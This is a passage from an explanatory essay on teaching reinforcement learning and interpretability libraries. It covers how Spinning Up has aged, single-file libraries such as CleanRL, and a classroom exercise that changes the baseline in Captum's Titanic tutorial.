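- They run DDPG with and without a hidden bug, compare the results, and explain the bug without looking at the correct code. A bonus question asks which settings would have hidden its effects.

The bonus question is particularly good for teaching about defaults because students have to think about how a setting could make broken code appear to work.

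Achiam's essay covers habits that students can't learn from the code. He advises readers to start with the simplest algorithm, which takes about 80 lines, test it on tasks that run in under five minutes, record many measurements, and repeat each experiment with at least three random seeds. He also recommends writing DQN, a well-known algorithm that Spinning Up doesn't include, so a student who follows the essay has to go beyond the library.

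### How Spinning Up aged

OpenAI added PyTorch versions of most algorithms in January 2020, then put the project in maintenance mode, with no major updates planned. Some parts have become outdated much faster than others.

| Part | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Derivation of the policy gradient | Still correct |
| Advice in the essay | Mostly still useful, though it predates coding assistants |
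| List of key papers | A reader called it somewhat outdated in 2023 |
| Installation | Uses Python 3.6, which stopped getting security fixes in 2021 |
| MuJoCo, the physics simulator for many examples | The instructions describe a paid licence, but it became free in 2021 |
| TRPO exercise | Needs version 1 of TensorFlow, because TRPO has no PyTorch version |

The copies also go out of date. The Chinese edition of OpenAI's documentation gives the path that the DDPG exercise had before the PyTorch update, so a student who typed it today wouldn't find the file.

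A teacher can therefore still assign the theory and the essay as they are, but should test every command before class. This is a reason to keep explanations separate from installation instructions, since a student who can't install the software may assume the whole course is obsolete. TRL has the opposite problem, because its code is current but some explanations describe older defaults.

### CleanRL and other single-file libraries

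A later library, *CleanRL* (Huang, Dossa and colleagues, 2021), took readable code further by putting each algorithm in a single file. Its basic PPO file has 321 lines, whereas a reader of a modular library might have to go through 7 to 15 files to understand PPO. Huang and colleagues don't present CleanRL as a successor to Spinning Up, but both projects allow repeated code so that a reader can follow an algorithm from start to finish.

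Spinning Up leaves out many implementation details for clarity, but Huang and colleagues keep them in because small ones can greatly affect performance. Their PPO file for Atari games differs from their basic one by about 30 lines, which contain nine details specific to Atari. A student can compare the two files to see what the games required.

Other projects have adopted the format. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names CORL, which covers learning from fixed datasets, and PureJaxRL.

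Altahhan counts CleanRL among the production libraries that hide the update rule behind optimisers and automatic differentiation. He has a point, since a PPO file shows the loss but leaves PyTorch to compute the change to the weights. But his own library also relies on PyTorch for gradients once students reach neural networks, so the difference is smaller than it sounds. *Teach, Don't Tell* raises the more basic objection that a beginner can't recover the ideas behind a program from its source code alone. A single file works best beside an explanation, as in Spinning Up.

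### An exercise for an assigned tutorial

An instructor can add some of this to any library tutorial by building an exercise around one default. Captum's Titanic tutorial is a convenient choice because it runs quickly:

1. Run the tutorial unchanged and save the average scores. Find the baseline it uses.
2. Predict in writing what will happen to the average score for age if the baseline is the average passenger instead of a row of zeros, and give a reason.
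3. Change only the baseline and compute the scores again for the same trained network.
4. Explain the difference, and state whether the network itself changed.
5. Find the paper that introduced the method and compare its advice on baselines with the library's default.

The positive and negative scores for age should now largely cancel, although the network hasn't changed. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline for which the model's output is close to zero, and students can check whether either of their baselines meets this condition. The same steps work for background data in SHAP or beta in TRL, although a TRL comparison needs several random seeds.

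Asking students to predict the result first has some support from physics teaching. Catherine Crouch and colleagues reported in 2004 that students who only watched a classroom demonstration understood the concept no better than students who hadn't seen it, while those who predicted the outcome first understood it significantly better. Nobody seems to have tested this with software defaults. Physics students usually have some intuition about falling objects, but a beginner may have none about baselines and simply guess, so the exercise requires a reason for the prediction.

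Asking students to change one setting follows the example of the TRPO exercise in Spinning Up, which OpenAI published without data on what students learned from it. Still, there is good reason to require the change, because only one of the practitioners who tried Fairlearn and AIF360 reasoned through the choice of metric without being told to.

The evidence for the explanation also comes from outside machine learning. In a 1994 experiment by Michelene Chi and colleagues, eighth-grade students who explained each sentence of a text on the circulatory system to themselves learned more than students who read it twice. Students could now have a coding assistant write the explanation, so an instructor might ask them to give it in a two-minute conversation.

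Finding the paper has the weakest support. Achiam recommends close reading of papers and their supplementary material, but that advice is for future researchers, and a student can easily find a title without reading the paper. Asking students for one specific difference between the paper and the library would make it harder to skip the reading.

The five steps have not been tested together. An instructor could get a rough idea of whether they work by waiting a week, giving the class a tutorial for a different library, and asking each student which default they would check first and why.
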